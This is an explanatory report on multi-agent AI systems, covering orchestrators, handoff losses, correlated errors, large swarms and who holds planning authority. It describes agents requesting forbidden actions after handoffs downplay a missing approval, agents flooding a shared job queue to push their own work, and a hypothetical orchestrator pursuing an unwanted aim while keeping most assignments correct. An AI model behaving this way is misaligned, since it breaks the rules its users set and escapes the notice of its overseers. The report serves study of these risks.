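In a workshop, Anthropic's Applied AI group redesigned an inventory assistant by moving work from subagents back into one loop. The original had a 400-line prompt and 12 tools, three of which called isolated subagents for forecasting, report writing and ordering. According to jc-aiwiki, it passed 62% of its tests when the presenter ran them live, not the 83% the presenter had assumed. The redesign relied on written skills and code, and kept one subagent "where isolation still matters", according to Claude briefs' *Agent Decomposition* (2026). Because the redesign changed the prompt, the tools and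 the subagents together, the case doesn't show how much harm the subagents had done.

### Evidence on trained orchestrators

None of these comparisons gives a trained orchestrator and a single agent fully matched budgets. The closest is Xu and colleagues' work on Mosaic, which trained the same small model both to delegate and to work alone. On BrowseComp, the version that learned to summarise its own history and continue beat the delegating version by about six points, with fewer sessions per question. For that model and that kind of question, training a single agent to manage its context worked better than training it to delegate.

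*PACE* contains another case. MAS-Orchestra, a method from Ke and colleagues that Tran and Kiela describe as learned orchestration, beat its developers' baselines by an average of 8.9 percentage points. In a later audit, it fell 2.4 points behind. The figures come from different tests, so they aren't repeat measurements, but a method's first published comparison is a weak basis on its own for judging a trained orchestrator.

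SwarmBench also includes Kimi K2.5, the best-documented trained orchestrator. Of ten models that directed the same pool of subagents, Kimi kept the most subagents running at once, but its average score of 32.81 placed it ninth. GPT-5.4 came first with 50.49. Only GPT-5.4 beat Kimi at diagnosing software failures. On wide search, the kind of task Moonshot had trained it to do in parallel, Kimi scored 12.05 and GPT-5.4 scored 38.67.

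This isn't a fair test of Moonshot's training, because Kimi had learned to manage versions of itself and could use tools directly, while SwarmBench gave it unfamiliar subagents and barred every orchestrator from using tools. The models also differ in general ability. But the result fits the concern that a training bonus for parallel work may teach a model to start many subagents without teaching it to divide work well in a new setting.

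Written advice can also improve an orchestrator substantially. Gao and colleagues had a model summarise past runs into reusable workflows, short tips and notes on what each subagent model did well. Adding notes from GPT-5.4's runs to the prompt raised Claude Haiku 4.5's survey-writing score from 40.50 to 51.44, a larger gain than the swarm had shown over the single agent with the same budget. But advice from the wrong task could hurt, as when notes from document-understanding runs lowered Haiku's wide-search score from 19.05 to 11.42. A fair test of learned orchestration would therefore compare it, at the same cost, with both a single agent and an untrained orchestrator that has good notes for the task.

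## What gets lost or repeated between agents

A subagent has its own context, so the orchestrator has to put what the subagent needs in the assignment, and the subagent has to put what the orchestrator needs in its report. A model can omit or change information in either one.

### A requirement that disappears in one sentence

Suppose a shop owner wants to stock bicycle helmets:

| Stage | Text |
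|---|---|
| Owner's request | "Find us a helmet supplier under €40 apiece. We only sell helmets from EU factories." |
| Orchestrator's assignment | "Find EU suppliers of bicycle helmets under €40." |
| Subagent's reading | The company must have its head office in the EU. |
| Subagent's report | "Company A, Munich, €38. EU supplier: yes." |
| Final answer | "Company A meets your requirements at €38 a helmet." |

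The subagent read on a web page that Company A's factory is in Vietnam, but the assignment gave it no reason to mention this. The orchestrator still has the owner's request, and the report seems to satisfy it. If the orchestrator asks another subagent to check the report against the assignment, the report passes. No agent has both the request and the web page, which it would need to notice the mistake.

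*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mistake in a task that asked models for the release years of books. One title was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, as orchestrator, told its subagent to find the release year of the Lord Huron song of the same name, and the subagent correctly gave the song's year, 2015.

A handoff can also mention a requirement without presenting it as binding. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer finds that a document lacks the security approval it needs before it can go to a vendor. The handoff calls the approval "a formality", and the next agent acknowledges that it is missing but asks to send the document anyway. When Sun and colleagues had models write handoffs that deferred such problems to someone else, 76.7% of the handoffs no longer treated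 the missing condition as a reason to stop. The next agent requested a forbidden action in 60.8% of cases. These handoffs were designed to encourage weakening the requirement, so ordinary handoffs may have lower rates.

### What the data-processing inequality rules out

By the data-processing inequality, which Tran and Kiela used to compare teams with single agents, a subagent can't restore information that its assignment left out unless it has another source. In the helmet example, let K be what the owner meant by "EU", A the assignment and R the report. If the subagent's only source about K is A, then

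I(K; R) ≤ I(K; A)

where I measures information, as before. Suppose half of all such owners care about the factory and half about the head office. The full request settles the question, which is worth one bit. If the orchestrator writes "EU suppliers" in both cases, the assignment carries zero bits about it, and so does every report and review based on the assignment. A longer chain of agents or a stronger subagent can't recover the missing bit.

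The final answer can still be right. A careful subagent might report both the head office and the factory, and the orchestrator, which has the request, could then reject Company A.

The inequality doesn't limit what the subagent can learn from new evidence. But web pages contain facts about suppliers and nothing about what this owner wants, so new evidence is much more useful for filling in a missing fact than a missing requirement.

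### How often handoffs lose something

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard early count of these failures. It covers seven frameworks and sorts failures into 14 types, called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Across 1,642 recorded runs, about 44% of the failures were problems of system design, such as agents departing from the task or not knowing when to stop. Another 32% were misalignment between agents, such as one agent ignoring another's input, and 24% were missing or faulty checks. These percentages are shares of failures, so they don't show how often a run fails. They also describe the frameworks of early 2025, before the first well-documented trained orchestrators.

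Newer studies measure losses at the handoff itself. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, gave models the work of a bank's compliance desk, where a fact such as a possible match on a sanctions list can oblige the agent to freeze an account. The table shows how many of the relevant facts that agents discovered then went missing in handoffs, on tasks where a fact had to cross two of them:

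| Model | Single agent | Three-stage pipeline | Orchestrator with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 22 of 26 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 | 1 of 18 |

The single agent has no handoffs, so it can't lose anything this way. With Qwen, the orchestrated team discovered more facts than the single agent but delivered only four of them. The team failed to escalate a risky case after losing warning signs, and escalated a harmless one after losing facts that would have cleared the customer. In both situations, one agent dropped the fact and another broke the rule. The counts are small, and the models completed only 8 of 596 runs correctly and within the rules, so the study provides little evidence about systems that can do the job.

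Stronger models seem to write better handoffs. In Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues' *AppSci-Bench* (2026), models build AI agents for businesses, and in one harness an orchestrator passes written instructions to a coding subagent. The exact names of input or output fields were lost in about 10% of builds, but the strongest models did not have this problem.

Capability helped less in *Lost in Delegation*, where an orchestrator could go wrong by relying on what it remembered. Stojanovska and colleagues tested four models on simple lookups, using the same model as orchestrator and subagent. Half of the test conditions concerned facts from before the models' training cutoffs, and half concerned newer facts. Average accuracy was:

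| Set-up | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent with web search | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator that must delegate | 77% | 66% |
| Orchestrator that may delegate | 74% | 64% |

Orchestrators tended to add details from memory to the assignments they gave subagents, such as an author or whether a title was a book or a film. When GPT-5 had to delegate and specified the medium, it was right for 93% of the older books and 6% of the newer ones. Working alone, it was right for 63% of the newer ones and could see when the search results contradicted its guess. A subagent sees the results but may treat the guess as part of its instructions. One subagent, asked about a film called *The Calamity Club*, found the 2026 novel three times and still answered 1913.

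All these orchestrators were prompted rather than trained, and comparable figures for learned orchestration are scarce. The closest work is *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), which applies MAST to systems that learn how their agents should collaborate. It also reports that the same method can produce different team structures in different training runs, so a failure rate measured on one trained orchestrator may not apply to another. Training on final answers should discourage careless paraphrases, but only if the grader checks the requirement that the paraphrase dropped. A grader that checked only the helmet's price would reward the orchestrator for answering "Company A".

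### Work that agents repeat

Orchestrators and subagents have separate contexts, and they repeat work partly because neither can see what the other has tried. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), however, says that some MAST failures, including repeated steps, assume a shared process and don't arise when each agent has its own context.

In one of Stojanovska and colleagues' runs, the orchestrator told a subagent to get economic growth figures from the World Bank's website. The site blocked the request, the subagent didn't report this, and the orchestrator kept sending out requests that were blocked the same way. A single agent would have had the error message in its context. When a website refused access, single agents got about 73% of the items right, compared with 54% for orchestrators that had to delegate. The two groups hit errors on different items, so lost error messages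 may explain only part of the gap.

Orchestrators also repeated work that had succeeded. After a subagent returned a correct answer about a newer fact, the orchestrator immediately delegated the same question again 8.8% of the time. Some of this may be sensible checking, since the orchestrator receives the answer without the evidence behind it. Orchestrators occasionally overruled correct reports. One subagent correctly dated the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* to 2016, but the orchestrator incorrectly recalled the year as 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong."

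### Why copies of one model are weak checks

A second opinion helps most when the second checker makes different mistakes. If each of two checkers misses an error with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 1% of errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, both miss 6.4%, and if the correlation is 1, the second checker adds nothing.

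Even different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on HELM, a collection of benchmarks. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Agreement was slightly higher for models from the same company and rose with the models' accuracy, so better models aren't necessarily better at checking one another. Copies of one model presumably agree even more often, since they share the same weights.

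Using models from different companies can still help. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic judge whether agents' work met specified criteria. The judges' errors overlapped by only 16.1% on average for research tasks and 20.6% for coding. This overlap measures whether judges fail on the same items, whereas the HELM figure measures whether models that have both failed give the same answer.

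Copies of a model behaved alike in several of Anthropic's multi-agent experiments. When 30 agents on the same model started building a game at the same time, 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". Agents in a writing workshop, given no guidance on subject, repeatedly titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another test, over half of the agents told to make something impressive chose to build either a ray tracer or a self-hosting compiler. Those working on similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

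Subagents get different assignments, which should make their results vary more, but the same orchestrator writes all the assignments. If it misreads the user's request and sends "find EU suppliers" to ten subagents, all ten reports can repeat the mistake. A copy of the model is a more useful checker if it gets the user's original words and the sources, because it then has information the first agent lacked.

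### Trusting reports too much or too little

An orchestrator has to judge reports on work it did not see. Anthropic tested this with an agent that made 10 to 15 decisions, such as choosing a route, based only on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one, but nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable. At higher lying rates, Claude Mythos 5's route choices stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. A subagent can cause the same problem without lying, because a confident report based on a misread page looks much the same to the orchestrator.

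Anthropic also tested the opposite mistake, ignoring a lone report that is right. In a "hidden profile" task, four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all share favour the wrong option, and the decisive facts for the right one are scattered among individual agents. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, because discussion drew them towards the evidence they had in common. A single agent with all the facts scored close to 100% with each model, so the models could weigh the evidence once it was in one place. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar forecasting case, in which criticism from peers eliminated a correct minority view.

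These agents were peers who voted. An orchestrator that collects every fact in its own context might avoid their mistake, but it would still depend on each subagent to recognise that its unusual finding matters and report it. Making the orchestrator more suspicious in general would help against the lying scout but hurt in the hidden-profile task, where the right answer depends on believing one dissenter.

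### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most direct repair is to pass the requirement on in full. Sun and colleagues took 64 damaged handoffs and restored the instruction to stop, the missing condition, who could resolve it, and what to do meanwhile. The next agent then recognised the problem in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%, and the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Telling the agent to check for authorisation, without repairing the handoff, also cut the rate to 1.6%. But 95.3% of those handoffs remained damaged, so a later agent without that instruction could still make the same mistake.

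*Facts Without Rules* (2026) compared five ways of writing a handoff between agents, from free text to a typed form with separate fields for facts and for limits on their use. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Signed but Not Safe* that stating the limits explicitly reduced privacy leaks, but that the typed form did not reliably beat free text.

Chen and colleagues had the orchestrator copy each requirement word for word from the request and add a rule that a program could check. On the same runs, some of which included attacks, the program caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke a requirement, while a language model checker caught 59.0%. When the researchers supplied a correct list of requirements, no violations got through, which left the orchestrator's first reading of the request as the remaining weakness. The method also needs requirements that code can test, so it suits a spending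 limit better than a request for a friendly tone.

Stojanovska and colleagues got mixed results from asking subagents to report blocked pages. With this request, GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth figures when it had to delegate rose from 35% to 44%, still far below the 89% it scored alone. The smaller model gpt-oss-120b fell from 73% to 64%.

In the system from Feng and colleagues, subagents can ask for changes during a run, and each request includes a progress report and the supporting tool outputs. When the researchers randomly removed a tool during a run, the system recovered 92% of the time, with an average delay of 1.67 steps. They also had the orchestrator check in every 5, 10 or 20 steps. More frequent checks improved recovery but added overhead, and they could interrupt the work enough to lower overall success.

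The gains were largest where conditions changed during the task. The table compares success rates for the system and for AOrchestra, whose subagents report only at the end. Both used Gemini 3 Flash as orchestrator and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for the subagents:

| Benchmark | AOrchestra | With reports during the run |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions) | 75.2% | 77.6% |
| GAIA2 (assistant tasks in a changing environment) | 43.0% | 55.5% |
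| GAIA2, adaptability tasks only | 24.1% | 46.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.0% | 79.0% |

Training an orchestrator on these requests is one of the few remedies for handoff problems that have been tested in learned orchestration. A small orchestrator that Feng and colleagues trained this way scored 49.2% on GAIA2, compared with 46.1% when it learned only from final results. This feedback is only available when the subagent notices that something is wrong. The subagent in the helmet example found a supplier that matched its assignment, so it would have had nothing to ask.

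## Running hundreds or thousands of agents at once

The agents in a small team exchange assignments and reports. Agents in larger teams often share something they can all change, such as the files of a software project, so one agent can undo another's work. Large teams already do commercial work. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, 64 copies of Anthropic's Fable 5 did most of the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. The job took 11 days, cost about $165,000 and produced over a million lines of code. Moonshot offers swarms of up to 300 subagents, and OpenAI has put about 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem.

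### Why large teams collide

Programmers share files through version control, a system that records every change. An agent copies the project, edits its copy and submits the edits as a "commit". If two agents start from the same version and change the same lines, the system can't combine their edits automatically. This is a merge conflict, and an agent or a person has to decide what to keep.

Conflicts grow faster than the team does. Suppose n agents each edit one file, picked at random from 1,000. The expected number of pairs working on the same file is

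n(n − 1) / 2,000

Ten agents almost never collide (0.045 colliding pairs on average), but 100 produce about five colliding pairs and 1,000 produce about 500. Real agents tend to collide more often, because many of them work in the same few central files and copies of one model make similar choices.

Agents can also overload a shared machine. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents started programs that checked the queue 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117 of them.

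Planning gets harder too. If 1,000 subagents each return a 200-token report, the reports alone fill a 200,000-token context window. The full plan for a large program may not fit in one window either.

### Cursor's tree of planners and workers

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, ran into these problems with a swarm of agents that built a web browser from scratch. Cursor reported that hundreds of workers, all submitting code to the same branch (a line of development), wrote over a million lines in about a week. The browser was a proof of concept, far from polished software.

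*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) describes a redesigned swarm with two roles. Planners split a goal into pieces, and workers carry them out. The splitting is recursive, so the team forms a tree. For a database, the first planner might separate storage from query handling, another planner might divide storage into smaller jobs, and a worker at the bottom might write one function. The tree grows deeper where the task is more complicated.

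Lin's main argument for the tree is that it reduces what each agent has to keep in memory. A single agent has to hold the overall goal, its place in the plan and the details of the code in one context, and Lin thinks this is why single agents drift on long jobs. The swarm gives planning and coding to separate agents, so each context holds only one kind of material. Lin suspects this separation matters more than working in parallel. Kimi K2.5's results on BrowseComp fit this view, though a single agent with context resets got most of the same benefit there.

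Cursor also replaced Git, the usual version control system, because Git makes agents wait for one another when they submit changes. The browser swarm peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour, and the new system peaks at about 1,000 a second. Every change passes through this system, so collisions show up there first, and Cursor built several of its remedies into it.

One failure was "split-brain design", in which two planners that had no information about each other built the same concept in different ways. Even with that information, planners could block one another with competing edits. Cursor had agents record their decisions in shared design documents and link the relevant code to them, and the compiler checked the links. When edits clashed, a neutral agent resolved the conflict. Workers could also flag a file that had grown too large, and an outside agent would split it.

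Another problem was that the agents had learned to leave core code alone when working with people on existing projects, but in a new project someone has to fix the core. Cursor therefore let agents patch code outside their own areas, even if that broke something, and relied on compiler errors to show what else in the project had to change.

Cursor tried giving one reviewer the worker's full record, another only the output, and a third only the codebase. No single reviewer caught everything, but combining them made review more reliable. The agents also maintained a "field guide" of surprising findings, which every new agent received at the start. Cursor limited the guide's length so that it wouldn't fill their contexts.

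### Rebuilding SQLite

Cursor tested both swarms by having them write SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust. The agents had the 835-page SQLite manual but neither the source code nor internet access. Cursor scored the programs with a test suite the agents didn't know existed, which contained millions of database queries with known answers. The two swarms used the same models and had the same amount of time.

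After four hours, the new swarm had scored between 73% and 85%, depending on the models, and the old one between 11% and 77%. Every version of the new swarm later reached 100%. The difference was clearest with Grok 4.5 in both roles, where Cursor had to pause the old swarm. The Decoder gives these figures for the first two hours or so:

| Measure | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
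| Merge conflicts | About 70,000 | Under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |

Avoiding duplicated work explains the new swarm's success here better than the ability to handle 1,000 commits a second. That capacity can't explain it, because the swarm averaged only about one commit every seven seconds. The old swarm had three packages for SQL, the database's query language. In another pairing of models, the old swarm wrote 19,013 lines for its database engine and scored 97%, while the new one reached 100% with 4,645.

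Earlier, a Cursor engineer had told Willison that most commits in the browser project had no merge conflicts, because the harness divided the work effectively. The old swarm's trouble with SQLite suggests that this depended on the project. A browser may have more parts that agents can build separately.

The models had probably seen SQLite's public source code in training, so withholding it during the test didn't make the task unfamiliar. This applies to both swarms, so they can still be compared with each other. But none of the reported runs used only one agent. The "solo" runs in Cursor's results used one model for every role, with many agents. The results therefore can't show whether a swarm was the best way to do the job.

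The choice of model made a large difference to the cost:

| Planner | Workers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | $20,057 |

Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run. Replacing Opus workers with the cheaper Composer cut the total cost by 74%, and the same change with Fable as planner cut it by 89%. The Composer workers in the cheapest run cost $411, compared with $9,373 for the GPT-5.5 workers. The Decoder attributes this gap almost entirely to price, but token use also contributed, since the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the Composer run used 2.6 billion.

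A stronger planner didn't always save money. Fable used fewer tokens than Opus for planning, but its workers then needed far more to finish, perhaps because the plan left more for them to work out. Cursor also has a commercial interest in the result because, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains, Composer 2.5 is its own model, built on Kimi K2.5. Composer 2.5 served only as a worker in the mixed runs, so those runs don't test the orchestration training that Moonshot gave K2.5.

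Cursor's staff designed the two roles, the version control system and the rules for settling conflicts, while the planners decided how to divide SQLite and what to delegate. The old and new swarms ran on the same models, so the new swarm's improvement must have come from the harness and prompts. The results are evidence that better engineering around the models helps, but they don't show whether developers had trained the models to plan for other agents.

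### Sixteen agents without an orchestrator

Cursor's planners hand out the work, but agents can also choose their own. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler. Each agent usually picked the "next most obvious" problem and claimed it by putting a text file in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same problem, Git forced the second to pick another. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could generally resolve them.

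This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, since each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 of them didn't help.

Carlini solved this by splitting the kernel into many smaller problems. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in that selection. If it failed, the program could move some of the suspect files back to GCC and try again. This let different agents look for different bugs. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and finding them required a further search for pairs.

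Carlini also gave agents specialist jobs, including merging duplicate code, improving speed and criticising the design. The agents chose most of their own tasks and wrote the code, but a person designed the tests and found the most important way to divide the problem. Zhang notes that Anthropic has not disclosed whether it trained the agents to coordinate.

After two weeks and just under $20,000, the team had a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux for three types of processor. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, called it a "competent textbook implementation". The programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. New features kept breaking old ones, and Carlini thought the project had nearly reached the limits of the model.

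### Swarms that coordinate through a forum

In August 2026, Anthropic published two experiments in which agents could talk to one another on a shared forum. In the first, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security vulnerabilities. The agents shared a prompt, but each had its own virtual machine. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 vulnerabilities, while agents working independently found 21.

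The swarm used about 27 million tokens, or roughly 100,000 per vulnerability, and the independent agents used 6.5 million, or roughly 310,000 per vulnerability. But the independent agents were instructed to search only the core directories of each project, and about half of the swarm's findings came from outside them. Within the core directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per vulnerability.

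The swarm's freedom to look anywhere may therefore explain much of its advantage. A fairer test would give the independent agents the same freedom and the same number of tokens. The swarm found only 12 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the independent agents found, despite its larger budget.

Anthropic's researchers set up the forum and the review process, and the agents decided where to search. The agents also built their own tools and began to specialise in different kinds of vulnerability without being assigned specialties. They were peers with no orchestrator, so their specialisation shows that models can divide work among themselves, but not that training taught them to manage subagents.

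The second experiment left less room for error than finding vulnerabilities, where one agent's missed bug doesn't break another agent's work. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game in a shared code repository. Anthropic tried three prompts. One told the agents to form teams; another specified the teams, such as programming, artistic direction and playtesting; and the last made one agent the CEO and told the others to take assignments from it.

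The choice of prompt made little difference. All the games were bad, with incomprehensible interfaces and a pace no human could follow. This is weak evidence against having a CEO, since one might still help on a project the models can do well.

The choice of model mattered more. Anthropic measured how many pull requests (proposed changes to the main version) the agents merged, and how much they worked on files that other agents had helped write. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because their agents avoided one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 did well on both measures.

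A high merge rate can therefore mean that agents have stopped working together. Sonnet 5's better result might come from training for teamwork or from a general improvement, and Anthropic's account doesn't show which.

### Ten thousand agents on one proof

In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Credit for the proof is in dispute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) outlines how the company ran the agents that found it. The company used an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra and divided the agents into groups whose members could communicate. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once.

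People made several of the most important decisions. OpenAI's staff asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to disprove it. They also tried related problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved that one in about 50 hours. The staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents over from other problems and gave them the Euler solution.

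Staff also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex to collect each group's most useful insights and put them into new prompts for the others. The winning group received this kind of guidance. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

The agents reached the proof about 88 hours after the launch, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a formal version. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

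The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. That is about 48,000 tokens per message, so on average the agents did a lot of work between messages. A group of 10,000 agents has about 50 million pairs, so most pairs can't have exchanged private messages. The agents may have used a forum, sent messages to many agents at once, or worked in smaller teams.

OpenAI doesn't explain which of these it was, whether the group had a lead agent, or who divided up the proof. It also doesn't say whether training had rewarded the model for coordinating, so the run can't count as evidence of learned orchestration. How much the size of the group helped is unclear too, because OpenAI switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through and gives no results for smaller groups working on Navier–Stokes with the same model and prompts.

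## Does one policy now hold the planning authority?

Planning authority is the power to decide which subtasks exist, who does them, with what instructions and tools, which results count, and when to stop. In most systems smaller than OpenAI's 10,000-agent group, we can tell who makes each of these decisions. If one trained policy makes them all, a flaw in it can affect a whole run, and nobody can find that flaw beforehand by reading a file.

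### Who makes each decision

| Decision | Fixed-role framework | Prompted orchestration | Learned orchestration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subtasks exist | The developer sets the stages, and a planner may list steps within them | The model, following written advice | The model, following habits from training |
| Who does each one | The developer | The model, from the agents on offer | The model, or in DEORCH a separate matcher |
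| Instructions | The developer writes the roles, and models write the messages | The model | The model |
| Tools | The developer | The model, within the harness's permissions | The model, within the harness's permissions |
| Which results count | A critic, under the developer's rule | The model | The model |
| When to stop | The developer's rule | The model, or a limit in the harness | The model, or a limit in the harness |

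The two right-hand columns are nearly identical. Most of the authority passes from the developer to the model as soon as an orchestrator replaces the fixed roles, even if the model was not trained to delegate. Training changes what guides the model's decisions. Anthropic's engineers could curb excessive delegation in their early Research system mainly by rewriting its prompts. A habit trained into the weights may take more training to remove, and nobody can find it by reading a prompt.

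Developers still influence a trained orchestrator by choosing the reward and the practice tasks. Moonshot, for example, picked tasks that favour splitting up the work. But these choices only make some decisions more likely, whereas a line of code in a 2023 pipeline could send every program to the critic.

Users can take individual planning decisions back from the model. In Claude Code, a user can name the subagent that must do a job, although according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude still writes the instructions. Users can also set a subagent's tools and model in a file, or stop Claude from delegating at all. Another feature, dynamic workflows, leaves more decisions to Claude. Claude writes a program that starts and coordinates subagents, and according to Anthropic's *A harness for every task*, that program can choose each subagent's model and whether it works in its own copy of the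 project.

### The argument for concentration

The argument that learned orchestration concentrates planning in a risky way goes like this:

1. Training moves planning decisions out of files that people can read and into a model's weights.
2. When a developer freezes the subagents, only the orchestrator adapts to the reward.
3. Subagents know only what the orchestrator tells them about the task, so they are badly placed to notice a mistake in the plan.
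4. An error or an unwanted aim in the orchestrator's policy can therefore reach every part of a run.

Suppose an orchestrator sends 100 subagents to look up one company each. If each subagent independently gets its company wrong 2% of the time, a run has two wrong entries on average. If the subagents make no mistakes but the orchestrator misreads the request in 2% of runs, the average is still two, but 98% of runs are perfect and the other 2% are entirely wrong.

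Giving each company to two subagents would expose most of the scattered errors but none of the orchestrator's. But concentrated errors can be easier for an outsider to spot. A user who checked five entries against the original request would always catch the orchestrator's mistake, but would catch a scattered one only about a tenth of the time.

An unwanted aim in an orchestrator would be harder to spot than a misreading, because the orchestrator could pursue it through a few assignments and keep the rest correct. The experiments so far cover mistakes and manipulation, not aims learned in training.

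### Older teams often ran on one model too

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) noted in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* that most multi-agent systems of the time used the same language model for every agent. A blind spot in that model could therefore already affect every role. Learned orchestration has mostly moved planning authority from the developer to the policy, rather than merging many policies into one.

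That move still matters. A developer's mistake in a pipeline also affects every run, but someone can find it by reading the file and correct it once, and the pipeline usually belongs to one product. A popular orchestrator plans for all its developer's customers, so the same flaw can turn up in unrelated teams.

One policy can also plan through many agents, or plan for workers that run on other models:

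| System | Who divides the work | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 swarm | One orchestrator | Subagents based on the same model |
| Cursor's cheapest SQLite run | A tree of planners, all Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 |
| Carlini's compiler team | 16 copies of Opus 4.6, with a person's help | The same 16 copies |
| Conductor | One trained orchestrator | A pool of frozen, powerful models |
| DEORCH | A trained planner, with a separate matcher to pick the workers | Frozen models |

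Conductor, as Wu and Lu describe it, learns to split the task, assign each part and specify how workers share their results. Using different models for the workers makes them less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes, but one policy still does the planning. DEORCH divides that authority between a planner that only splits the task and a matcher that only picks the models. Wu and Lu separated the two so that they could add new workers without retraining the planner, and the system still beat the other automatic methods they tested. The division could also guard against a biased choice of workers, though a bad split would still affect all of them.

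Peer teams have no orchestrator. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) replaces the main agent with a shared record and a queue of tasks. Agents claim tasks from the queue and publish their findings, so no single agent's context limits the whole run. But if the agents are all copies of one model, one policy still makes the decisions, and the copies may misjudge a task in the same way.

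A team without a leader can also develop faults that affect the whole group. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction among language models can magnify the biases of individual models, create new ones or override a model's own preferences. These effects changed with group size, but not proportionally, so a test on a small team may not predict how a large one behaves.

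### How far subagents and harnesses can resist

In PARL and E³-ORCH, only the orchestrator adapts to the reward. Mosaic and SHARP train one set of weights for both roles, which keeps the planner and the workers alike. Freezing the subagents might be a safeguard, because a frozen subagent keeps whatever tendency it had to refuse an instruction or report a problem. A subagent trained with the orchestrator on a shared score could learn to stop objecting if objecting lowered that score. This is a conjecture, because the main results for these methods measure accuracy and cost, not how often subagents object.

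The premise that subagents receive only the information the orchestrator gives them also has exceptions. AOrchestra's subagents saw the user's original question, forks in Claude Code inherit the whole conversation, and Cursor's agents shared design documents. A subagent that can see the user's own words can detect when its assignment contradicts them.

A subagent also has to object when it receives a bad instruction. Huang and colleagues gave a three-agent programming team a coder that kept making subtle errors, and the team's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 43.3%. Adding a line to each agent's profile that let it challenge incoming messages brought accuracy back to 70.7%. An extra agent that inspected and corrected every message brought it to 74.4%, and the two measures together brought it to 75.0%. But these agents were mostly correcting a peer. In a two-agent team, the assistant had trouble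 recognising bad instructions from the agent in charge, and Huang and colleagues attribute this to the assistant's role of simply following instructions.

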